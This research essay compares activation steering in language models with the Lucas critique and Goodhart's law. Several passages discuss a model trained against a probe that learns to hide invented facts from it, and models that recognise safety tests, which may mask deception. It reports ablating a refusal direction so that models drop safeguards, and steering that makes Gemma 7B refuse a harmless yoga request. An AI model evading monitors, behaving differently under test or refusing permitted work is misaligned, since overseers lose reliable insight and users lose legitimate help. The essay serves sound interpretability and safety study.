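# Do activation steering relationships hold when they are used to control a model?

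## Reading directions from a model and steering with them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while producing each word, rather than by rewording the prompt or retraining the model. Researchers first find a pattern in those numbers, called a direction, whose strength rises and falls with some behaviour, such as refusing a request or inventing a fact. They then strengthen or weaken that pattern and expect the behaviour to change with it.

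In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a single direction for both reading and steering. They looked in three open models for the direction that separates how a model behaves as a helpful assistant from how it behaves when playing a ghost, a bard or a demon. They then started 2,750 conversations by giving the model a role and a harmless question, measured how far each reply was from the assistant end, and followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer in the second turn. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The direction also misses an obvious difference between roles, since a model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant end as one playing a demon, but the demon does more harm.

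Lu and colleagues then set a minimum for the activity along the direction, and raised the activity to that minimum whenever it fell below. In two of the models, harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on four tests of general ability. They chose the minimum by comparing several values on these same evaluations, so the figure is closer to a best case than to what we should expect on new prompts.

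Here the correlation had the right sign, but it came from conversations in which nobody had changed the model's internals. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that we cannot trust relationships observed under one policy to predict the effects of another, because people adapt to the policy. A similar problem may arise in language models. If a direction correlates with a behaviour when nobody interferes, does the relationship still hold when people use the direction to steer or train the model?

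### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Braun (2025) describes the steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The model first replaces each token with an ID number ("cat" might become 1777), then replaces the ID with a long list of numbers. A stack of layers adjusts the list one layer at a time, partly by using information from the other tokens. A final step turns the last list into a probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that it comes next. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

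An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B, the model Braun studied, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

Each layer reads the token's list of numbers, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the token's original list plus everything the earlier layers have added. A researcher can therefore add numbers halfway through the layers in the same way a layer does, and the addition stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

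### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. If v is the direction and h is the activation, the projection v·h (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how far h lies along v. A model represents a concept as a direction if this projection is high where the concept is present and low where it is absent, and ideally higher the more of the concept there is. The idea goes back to word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so one direction seemed to represent gender.

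Researchers dispute how general this is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports counterexamples to the strong claim that every concept has a direction. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether a concept appears to have a direction also depends on how researchers define it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99 per cent accuracy.

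The survey also distinguishes the claim that a linear classifier can measure the concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. Earlier theoretical work by Park and colleagues showed that the two coincide under a suitable choice of geometry. Lee and colleagues point out that this result covers only the model's last layer. Most steering takes place in the middle layers, where the theory doesn't guarantee that the two coincide and only experiments can show whether they do.

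### Finding a direction

The commonest recipe is the difference in means. Researchers collect one set of inputs with the behaviour and one without. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, for example, used 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real things. They ran the model on each question and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. The next step is to average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. Dividing by the length of the result, as in *Selective Steering* (2026), gives an arrow of length one:

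v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where μ₊ is the average with the behaviour and μ₋ the average without it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two replies that invent facts have activations (4, 5) and (4, 1), and two accurate replies have (1, 1) and (1, −3). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), and their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The projections of the inventing replies are 6.4 and 3.2, and those of the accurate replies are 1.4 and −1.8. Any cut-off between 1.4 and 3.2 sorts all four correctly.

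The main alternative to a difference in means is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. A logistic-regression probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels, and the weights then form a direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) puts all the numbers on a common scale, penalises large weights, and scores new text by projecting its activations onto this direction, as with a difference in means.

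Without the penalty, logistic regression on the four toy activations approaches the direction (1, 0). It drops the second number, which varies widely within each group, because the first number separates the groups perfectly. Both directions sort the four replies correctly, yet they are 53 degrees apart.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why this happens. If another feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the concept's, logistic regression tilts away from the concept's direction to cancel the interference, while the difference in means does not. In tests on true and false statements, the two methods were about equally accurate as classifiers, but the difference in means had more causal influence on what the model wrote, so classification accuracy alone is not enough to choose a direction for steering.

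Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. These entries, called features, often match a recognisable topic. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge.

### Steering along a direction

To steer, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

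h′ = h + αv

The added vector is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. In the toy example, steering the accurate reply at (1, 1) with α = 5 moves it to (4, 5), the activation of one of the inventing replies. Its projection rises by 5, from 1.4 to 6.4. Because v has length one, steering always raises the projection by α. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, stress that this is true whatever happens to the behaviour. Checking whether steering worked therefore requires looking at the model's output, not the projection.

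The method took its present form in 2023. In August, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations on other prompts, which they called activation addition. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (*Representation Engineering*, 2023) named the wider field and divided it into reading and control. In December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, 2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters, so that subtracting their activations would cancel whatever they shared.

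Steering requires choosing a layer, a set of token positions and a strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add it throughout the prompt as well. The sign of α determines whether steering is meant to promote or suppress the behaviour, and if α is too large the text becomes incoherent. Strengths are hard to compare between papers because some multiply the raw difference in means and others multiply a unit vector rescaled to suit the layer. The protocol in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) picks the layer only by its effect on the behaviour. It then picks the strength that gives the largest gain while keeping lost capability within set limits, and fixes both choices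 before the final test.

Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a weakness because the method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. Ablation removes the direction using h′ = h − (v·h)v, which sets the projection to zero whatever its starting value. The floor that Lu and colleagues used also depends on the current projection, raising it only if it is below a minimum.

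### The observed slope and the interventional slope

Let B be a score for the behaviour, such as a judge's rating of how much a reply invents. Run the model on many prompts without steering, record v·h and B each time, and fit a straight line. The slope of that line is the observed slope:

observed slope = Cov(B, v·h) / Var(v·h)

Steering the model at several strengths and fitting a line of B on α gives the interventional slope. If v has length one and α carries no further scaling, one unit of α raises the projection by one unit, so both slopes measure the change in behaviour per unit of projection. They would agree if activity along v drove the behaviour and nothing else that affects the behaviour varied with that activity.

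The observed relationship and the effect of an intervention can also have opposite signs. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (2026) gives a numerical example from outside language models. Raising a quantity Z by one unit raises an outcome by 2. In the observed data, however, a second quantity usually rises with Z and lowers the outcome by more. A regression of the outcome on Z alone has a slope of −0.97 and explains 90 per cent of the variance. Someone who relied on it and raised Z by 2 would expect a fall of about 1.94 and get a rise of 4. More data of the same kind would not help, because the regression already gives a precise estimate of the observed relationship, which is different from the effect of raising Z. The prompt can cause the same problem in a language model, since wording that changes the projection may also change the behaviour by another route.

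Ong and colleagues measure interventional slopes directly. They steer at five evenly spaced strengths, generate four replies at each, and have a second model score the replies from 1 to 4. They then fit a line for each prompt and average the slopes over up to 96 prompts. A rougher slope can be calculated from the results of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 13B. The average probability that the model gave to the fact-inventing answer was 0.42 at a multiplier of −1, 0.54 without steering and 0.78 at +1. The slope is 0.18 per unit of multiplier, but the increase at +1 was twice the decrease at −1. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. The fitted slope is 0.02, even though steering in either direction lowered the probability.

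How much of the steering effect one slope can summarise therefore has to be measured. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports response curves that are not straight lines, and cautions against treating a fitted slope as the whole effect. Ong and colleagues found only minor curvature, but they had first restricted the steering strengths to a range in which the text stayed intact. An interventional slope is hard to interpret without the range of α over which it was fitted.

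### Frozen weights and training

Steering leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged, so removing the steering vector restores the original model. Later layers respond to the altered residual stream, and each new token builds on text the steered model has already written, but the model cannot relearn anything in response to steering.

Training changes the weights themselves. A developer who wants a model to make things up less often could penalise it during training whenever a probe for invention gives a high reading. Using a reading as a reward, a penalty or a constraint while the weights change is called training pressure. Training then favours any change that lowers the reading, so the model might make things up less often, or it might do so as much as before with activations that the probe no longer detects.

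That second outcome is closer to Lucas's argument, because the system being measured adapts to the use of the measurement. Steering a frozen model can fail without any such adaptation. The direction may never have caused the behaviour, or steering may push the activations outside the range where the relationship was observed.

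## The case that observed relationships fail once policy relies on them

In the early 1970s, economists tested policies on large statistical models of the economy before recommending them to governments. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these tests could not work, however well the models forecast. Economists had fitted the models to past data on prices, wages, income and spending, and the models predicted the next few quarters with some success. They also implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, a trade-off that economic theory gave no reason to expect.

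Lucas argued that even if economists estimated their equations perfectly, the equations would describe how the economy works under past policies, and a new policy changes how it works. He still praised economists' forecasts and expected them to improve.

### Why the estimated numbers move

Lucas wrote the standard model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y(t) is the state of the economy in period t (prices, output, employment), x(t) is whatever acts on it from outside, including taxes and government spending, and ε(t) is a set of random shocks. F is the form of the equations. θ is the list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as how much of an extra pound people spend. To evaluate a policy, economists choose a path for x, keep F and θ as estimated, and calculate the path of y.

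The calculation is valid only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses. But θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. A household deciding whether to spend a tax rebate has to guess whether another will come next year, and a sensible guess depends on what the government usually does. When that changes, people revise their guesses and then their spending, so θ changes. Anyone who holds θ fixed assumes that people still expect the old policy after it has ended.

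Lucas used forecasters' own practice to explain why their forecasts succeeded even though θ moves. They ignored data from before 1947 and re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its forecasts by the average error. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model that fits this practice, in which θ takes a small random step each period. If each quarterly step has a variance of 0.01, θ typically moves by 0.1 in one quarter, which hardly affects a forecast, but by 1 over 100 quarters, and the uncertainty keeps growing without limit. Forecasters can therefore have an excellent record over a few quarters and know nothing about the long run, so Lucas concluded that the record is no evidence that policy simulations are accurate.

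He also rejected the hope that θ would change slowly enough for short-run policy advice. For example, when people know that an income tax surcharge is temporary, they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income because they expect it to recover.

### Spending and income

Lucas's consumption example uses Milton Friedman's theory of spending. Income y has a permanent part, yₚ, which is roughly what a person can expect to earn over the long run, and a transitory part, v, such as a bonus or a week of lost work. People spend a fraction k of the permanent part, give or take some random variation u:

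y = yₚ + v

c = k·yₚ + u

An economist who sees only total income and total spending, and fits a straight line, gets the slope

Cov(c, y) / Var(y) = k·Var(yₚ) / (Var(yₚ) + Var(v))

This is the same calculation as the observed slope of a behaviour on a projection, with income replacing the projection and spending replacing the behaviour.

Suppose k is 0.9, the variance of permanent income is 4 and the variance of transitory income is 1. The slope is then 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72. If the government introduces random bonuses and levies that average zero and raise the transitory variance to 4, k stays at 0.9 but the slope falls to 0.9 × 4/8 = 0.45. Someone whose income is 10 above average now spends 4.5 more than average, down from 7.2. An economist who still used the old slope would overstate this difference by 60 per cent.

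The change comes from people's own reasoning if they cannot see which part of their income is permanent and have to infer it from their pay. If both parts of income are normally distributed, their best guess under the old policy is that four-fifths of an unusual rise is permanent. Under the new policy, their best guess is half. They respond less to the same rise because their pay has become worse evidence about their future income. Lucas used a fuller version by John Muth, in which people estimate their permanent income from a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that depend on how noisy income is.

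The old slope also fails for simpler policies. If the government announces a permanent increase of 10 in everyone's income, spending rises by 9 rather than 7.2. If it adds 10 and everyone knows it is a one-time payment, permanent income and spending barely change. The slope of 0.72 is an average over the mix of permanent and transitory changes in the old data.

A policy's effect can depend heavily on what people expect. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit for investment affects firms' demand for equipment, assuming that firms regard every change in the credit as permanent. Lucas worked out the effect of a credit of the same size if firms know that it lasts one year at a time and is absent for five years on average in between. Firms then hurry to buy while the credit lasts. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, the effect on the amount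 of capital they want is about 4.5 times as large as under Hall and Jorgenson's assumption.

### The Phillips curve

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls the belief that policy could exploit this relationship a classic example of the error. In Lucas's account, sellers who see the price of their own goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for those goods has risen or all prices are rising, so they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand and produce more. Output therefore rises above normal by some multiple of unexpected inflation. Suppose the multiple is 0.5 and people expect 2 per cent inflation. A year of 4 per cent inflation then raises output by 1 per cent, and data from a period of steady expectations show a stable slope of 0.5. If the government later aims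 for 4 per cent every year, sellers come to expect it and the gain disappears. The multiple also shrinks when the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers learn that a rise in their own price is weaker evidence of higher demand.

### Rules and surprises

Lucas offered a replacement for the standard method. He described policy as a rule with settings λ, which determines what the government does in each state of the economy, and let the estimated numbers depend on those settings:

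x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

Here η(t) is the part of policy that the rule leaves to chance. Economists then have to estimate how θ varies with λ. Lucas thought they could do so only for rules that people understand. If a government changes policy without announcing a rule, people learn of the change gradually and θ moves unpredictably. He concluded that governments have to tell citizens what rules they will follow if they want to forecast how citizens will respond.

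Lucas claimed little originality for the argument. Ragnar Frisch had presented the logic in 1938, and Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944. Lucas credited Jacob Marschak's 1953 essay on measurement for policy and prediction, among others. His contribution was to use the argument to criticize the models that governments were using. Economists later tested how much the parameters θ change in practice, and some argued that small enough interventions do not change them.

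### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, reached a similar conclusion from the failure of monetary targets. Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first statement of the law to a paper for the bank's conference in Sydney in July 1975.

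Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he had meant his law as a throwaway line and had based it on only limited observation, whereas Lucas had a theory. He thought it contained the core of Lucas's critique but covered more. For example, authorities that set a target may change their own behaviour so that they can claim to have met it.

Goodhart's law concerns regularities that are real rather than accidental. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates it with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, people would marry without rings.

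Later writers have used "Goodhart's law" to refer to several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart or Lucas originally discussed.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing cases with a high proxy also favors cases where the noise happens to be high. If the goal and the noise vary equally, a case that scores 4 above average on the proxy is on average only 2 above on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest variant to correct, since statistics can allow for the noise. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this hardly seems to be what the original law was about. A developer who samples 100 replies and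 keeps the one with the lowest reading on a probe for invented facts would have this problem. Steering a single reply would not cause it, because no reply is being selected from a group.

Extremal failures occur when the proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. The same kind of failure can occur when a curve looks straight over a narrow range and someone extends the line beyond it. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate than noise, because the change can be abrupt.

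The causal variant occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without improving what the pupils know. Ablating a direction in a language model is similar, since it sets the reading to zero regardless of what produced it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the models that score replies during training, describes a subtler case. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. Training on a score that rewards length then produces longer answers that are no better.

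Adversarial failures involve someone else with their own goals. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, but warned that later models might be able to. Lucas's households fit this category only loosely, because their goal is to manage their money and the government's old estimates fail as a by-product.

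### From economies to steering

Lucas was writing about people, so applying his argument to activation steering takes some premises of its own:

1. Researchers choose a direction because activity along it goes with a behaviour in runs where nobody intervenes.
2. In those runs, the prompt and the earlier layers produce that activity, and they also produce other activity that may affect the behaviour.
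3. Steering changes the activity along the direction and leaves the prompt and the earlier layers as they were.
4. The observed slope therefore predicts the effect of steering only if the activity drives the behaviour, does so at the same rate at the levels that steering reaches, and goes on doing so once people use it for control.
5. A strong correlation in runs without steering establishes none of these conditions.

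So a strong observed relationship is not enough to predict what steering will do. Steering may still work, however. For instance, setting a floor on the assistant direction made harmful replies rarer. The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because many researchers choose the layer and strength by testing how steering affects the behaviour, so they are no longer relying on the observed slope alone. The argument applies most strongly to directions that researchers have tested only as detectors.

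The conditions in the fourth premise can fail separately, and the difference affects what a researcher should do next.

**The relationship was never causal.** Suppose that obscure questions make a model invent facts, and also raise activity along a direction that the later layers do not use to produce the output. Let w be the obscurity of a question, and let the projection onto that direction be w and the invention score be 2w. The observed slope is 2. Steering raises the projection but leaves w unchanged, so the score does not change and the interventional slope is 0. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that research on the internals of language models has a general weakness of drawing causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates what we can learn by observing, by intervening, and by asking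 what would have happened otherwise. A correlation between a projection and a behaviour belongs to the first level, observation, while a prediction about steering belongs to the second, intervention.

**The relationship was causal only within the observed range.** The projections of the four toy replies ran from −1.8 to 6.4. A steering strength of 5 left the accurate reply at (1, 1) within that range, but a strength of 50 would move it to (31, 41), with a projection of 51.4, eight times the highest in the data. Invention may really rise with the projection between −1.8 and 6.4, but the data don't show what the later layers do at 51.4. The model might invent more, write nonsense or return to accurate answers. The remedy for this problem, called extremal failure, is to stay within the range or measure the response outside it.

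**The system adapts to the intervention.** In this case the direction does cause the behaviour at ordinary levels of activity, but using the relationship changes it. This could happen to the developer who penalises a probe's reading during training, if the model learns to invent facts without raising the reading. The original slope and any earlier steering experiments were right when researchers measured them, but they don't predict what the model does after training, because training has changed how it works.

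Lucas's own objection concerns only adaptation to the policy. He said it did not depend on any gap between the estimated structure and the true one before the policy changed. A steering direction that was never causal is such a gap, and so is a linear fit extrapolated beyond its data. Economists knew about both of these more ordinary mistakes long before 1976, and attributing them to the Lucas critique wrongly invokes its authority.

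### A frozen network under steering

A language model's resemblance to an economy depends on whether its weights can change. In Lucas's equation, θ would be the weights, x the prompt and steering vector, and ε the randomness in sampling each token. When the weights are frozen, θ stays the same however x changes. Steering a frozen model therefore meets the assumption that Lucas said economies violate, and if the steering fails, the researcher was wrong about the function F.

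Repeating an intervention can change how people respond to it, but it doesn't change how a frozen model responds. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers a central bank that uses a series of surprises to keep an interest rate on a chosen path. People who look ahead would notice that the surprises all go in the same direction, revise their beliefs about future policy and act differently, so responses estimated from past data would no longer apply. A frozen model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so steering it is like surprising it for the first time in each conversation. A company can add the same vector in a million conversations, and the model will respond in the last as it would have in the first.

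Lucas did not think the old method became reliable when a policy took people by surprise, however. When a government fools people, he wrote, his own theory gives no clear guidance, and there is no reason to expect the old equations to do better. A steering vector likewise puts a model in a state that its training may not have prepared it for, and the observed slope is a poor guide to how the model behaves in that state. But unlike economists, researchers can run the same model on the same prompt with and without the vector, as many times as they like, and measure the response.

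Steering can also follow a rule without raising Lucas's problem. The floor on the assistant direction is a rule of the form x = G(y, λ), where λ is the minimum, because the amount added depends on the current activation. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses a more elaborate rule from engineering. At each layer, it treats the difference in means between two contrasting datasets as an error, and computes the steering vector from the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. This is meant to remove an error that simpler steering methods leave behind. Changing the controller's settings changes the activations but not the frozen weights, so θ does not depend on λ. Lucas's argument depends on the system adjusting to the rule, which a frozen network cannot do by learning.

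However, the slope can change even when the weights are fixed. A steered model reads its own text as it writes, and its weights may include ways of correcting text that has gone wrong, so a vector might affect the tenth sentence differently from the first. Similarly, k for Lucas's households stayed at 0.9 while the slope of their spending on income fell. In both cases, the person intervening has measured only a relationship that varies, not the stable quantity underlying it.

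### A prediction that steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online essay, predicts that adding a single vector will become less effective as models improve. It mentions neither Lucas nor Goodhart. It argues that steering works only within a range of strengths, because a model recovers from weak steering and loses its competence under strong steering. The author compares weak steering of a person to an intrusive thought, which most people ignore, and strong steering to a delusion, which makes them less effective at everything. If more capable models recover from stronger steering but still break down at about the same strength, the usable range narrows and eventually disappears. A small experiment on Google's Gemma models led the author to think that the narrowing had begun.

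The author is especially concerned about steering a model so that it does not recognise a safety test. Developers rely on this steering to see how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. The essay traces how quickly such recognition grew in Anthropic's models, starting with an odd remark by Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. By February 2026, the testing company Apollo Research could not rule out that recognising tests had contributed to Claude Opus 4.6's low rates of deception. The author suggests that resistance to steering could grow at a similar pace.

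None of the three explanations offered for this result involves adaptation in Lucas's sense, because in each the model has not changed in response to steering. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which makes one vector easier to override. That redundancy would exist before anyone steered the model. A commenter suggests that in larger models a simple addition may push activations away from the states they normally occupy, which would be a failure of range. Another attributes the recovery to self-repair, in which a network compensates when part of it is disturbed, and thinks this emerges from ordinary training methods such as randomly switching off parts of the network. A direction found in one model could still fail in its successor because the weights are different, even if the successor's developers did not consider steering.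 Lucas's point would apply if they had trained the successor to resist steering. The author says it is fairly easy to train a model to notice steering, but a model that notices steering does not necessarily resist it.

The essay's argument about speed is weak because it rests on an analogy with a different ability, and because the author concedes that better steering methods might keep pace. But the author argues that safety would then depend on finding new methods for each generation of models, which would be worse than having one lasting method.

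### Training as a change of rule

Training fits Lucas's second pair of equations much better. A developer who adds a penalty for high probe readings has adopted a rule whose setting, λ, is the penalty's coefficient. The weights that training produces depend on that setting, so they can be written θ(λ). A slope measured in the original model describes θ(0), the weights with no penalty, but the developer wants to know what happens at another value of λ.

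In Manheim and Garrabrant's account of the cobra effect, a regulator adds a measure to an agent's existing goal, and the agent looks for the easiest way to raise the measure, including ways the regulator had not considered because they never varied in the earlier data. A training objective that combines a task reward with a penalty on a probe's reading has the same structure. If a model can lower the reading by moving its representation of invention to a different direction, and doing so loses less task reward than telling the truth, training favours the move.

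Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out the size of such an error in a simpler setting, where a prediction model is fitted to honest data and people later alter their inputs at a cost to themselves. If raising an input by d costs a person d²/2 and gains them b·d, where b is the slope the model gives to that input, their best choice is d = b, which inflates the prediction by b². With several inputs, the total error is the sum of the squared slopes, so slopes of 3 and 1 produce an error of 10, while slopes of 2 and 2 produce an error of 8. A penalty on squared weights, which statisticians already use for other reasons, therefore also protects against manipulation. However, Hennessy and Goodhart find that the standard penalties are wrong if the cost depends on the percentage by which people alter an input. For a probe used in training, the inputs would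 be the model's activations, and nobody has a comparable formula for how hard it is for a network to change them.

Computer scientists study the same loop under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts who will default on a loan. If the bank charges riskier applicants a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes them more likely to default, and the original prediction no longer matches what happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a map from a model's parameters to the data that results from deploying it. The usual response is to retrain on the new data, in the hope of reaching an equilibrium in which the predictor is the best one for the data it produces. A developer could likewise refit a probe after each round of training against it. The new probe would fit activations that the old one had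 helped to produce, and the next round would then train against the new probe.

The comparison with economic agents is loose even here. Lucas's households look ahead, and can change their spending the day a government announces a policy. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, makes whatever small changes improve the score on the current examples, so a model can adapt to a probe even if nothing in it represents the probe or anticipates its use.

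Economists also have a theory of how people will respond to a new rule, because they assume that people choose their best available option. A developer knows the training objective, but many different sets of weights can score well on it. Some produce an honest model, and others produce one that the probe can no longer read. Which kind training finds may depend on the size of the penalty, the kind of probe and how easily training can change the model's representations. Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on probe readings at all.

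## The case that a direction tested by intervention can be relied on

Lucas criticised economists for predicting the effects of new policies from records of the old ones. A defender of steering can accept this criticism and reply that it doesn't apply to steering. Researchers use passive data to find a candidate direction, but they then test it by adding it to the activations or removing it and reading what the model writes. If the behaviour stays the same, they discard the direction. On this view, researchers rely on the interventional slope, which they have measured, so even a large error in the observed slope would do no harm.

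### Seeing and doing

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. At the first level, a researcher compares p(refusal | h), the probability that the model refuses given its activation h, with the overall probability of refusal. If the two differ, the activation predicts refusal. But an earlier layer might encode something that affects both the activation and the refusal.

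At the second level, the researcher estimates p(refusal | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that she replaces the activation with h̃ and leaves the rest of the computation alone. The prompt no longer determines the activation, so a shared earlier cause cannot explain any change in refusal. At the third level, she takes a single prompt on which a jailbreak worked and asks what change to the activation would have made the model refuse.

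Evidence at one level does not settle a question at a higher level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about how models work internally, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method supported. Steering experiments do well by this standard if researchers claim only that pushing on a direction changes the model's behaviour.

### Invariance under intervention

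The philosopher James Woodward considers a relationship between X and Y causal if it would continue to hold under some range of interventions on X. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives the example of a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure causes storms and also moves the dial, so the dial predicts storms. If someone chose readings with a random number generator and nailed the dial in place at each one, it would stop predicting storms, which shows that the dial doesn't cause them.

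Some ways of changing X are useless for testing whether X causes Y. Woodward requires that the intervention fully account for the change in X, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to the other causes of Y. *Causation and Manipulability*, an encyclopedia article, uses the placebo effect to show how an intervention can fail the second requirement. Patients who take a useless drug may recover faster because they are receiving treatment.

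Adding a fixed vector meets these requirements well if X is the projection along v, because it changes only that projection, and by the same amount for every prompt. A floor like the one Lu and colleagues set on the assistant direction meets them less well, because the amount added depends on the prompt. *Causation and Manipulability* describes a similar problem, in which an experimenter looks at the atmospheric pressure before deciding where to set the dial. With a language model, we can solve this problem by comparing runs of the same prompt with and without the floor. Woodward notes that such a comparison is impossible for a single patient in a drug trial.

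The requirements are harder to meet if X is a concept, such as how harmful the model represents the request to be. If v also points partly towards formality, adding it may change refusal through both harmfulness and formality, and the researcher cannot tell how much each contributed.

Woodward treats whether X causes Y as a yes-or-no question, but he holds that some causal relationships are more invariant than others, meaning they hold under a wider range of conditions. In *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, his example of a highly invariant relationship is that shooting someone through the heart at close range would kill them whatever the weather or their income. Dropping a sheet of paper from a tall building also causes it to land in a particular spot, but this relationship is less invariant because a slightly different wind would have carried the paper elsewhere. More invariant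 relationships carry over better to new situations and offer more control.

A successful steering experiment shows that a relationship holds under the interventions tried, on the prompts used. That is more than economists knew about the Phillips curve. The experiment doesn't show whether the relationship would also hold under other interventions or on other prompts.

### The refusal direction

The best-known success is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models are all old now, but the method is still in use.

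Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Chat models wrap each instruction in a template, which places a few fixed tokens between the instruction and the reply. They computed a difference in means at each of these tokens in every layer, which gave them a long list of candidate directions.

They then chose among the candidates by intervening. On 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless instructions, they measured the log-odds that the reply would begin with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They selected the direction whose removal lowered this score most on the harmful instructions, subject to three conditions:

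- Adding the direction had to raise the average score on harmless instructions above zero, the point at which a refusal is as likely as not.
- Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers, so that it was not simply a direction for writing the word "I".

The main tests used new instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token nearly eliminated these refusals. Llama 3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about a US president that it had previously declined to write. In a test on 100 harmless requests, adding the direction at a single layer caused refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, would no longer list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

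The evidence that adding the direction causes refusal is weaker in some models. In the selection step, adding it raised the average log-odds of refusing a harmless instruction to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only to 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, which is close to even odds.

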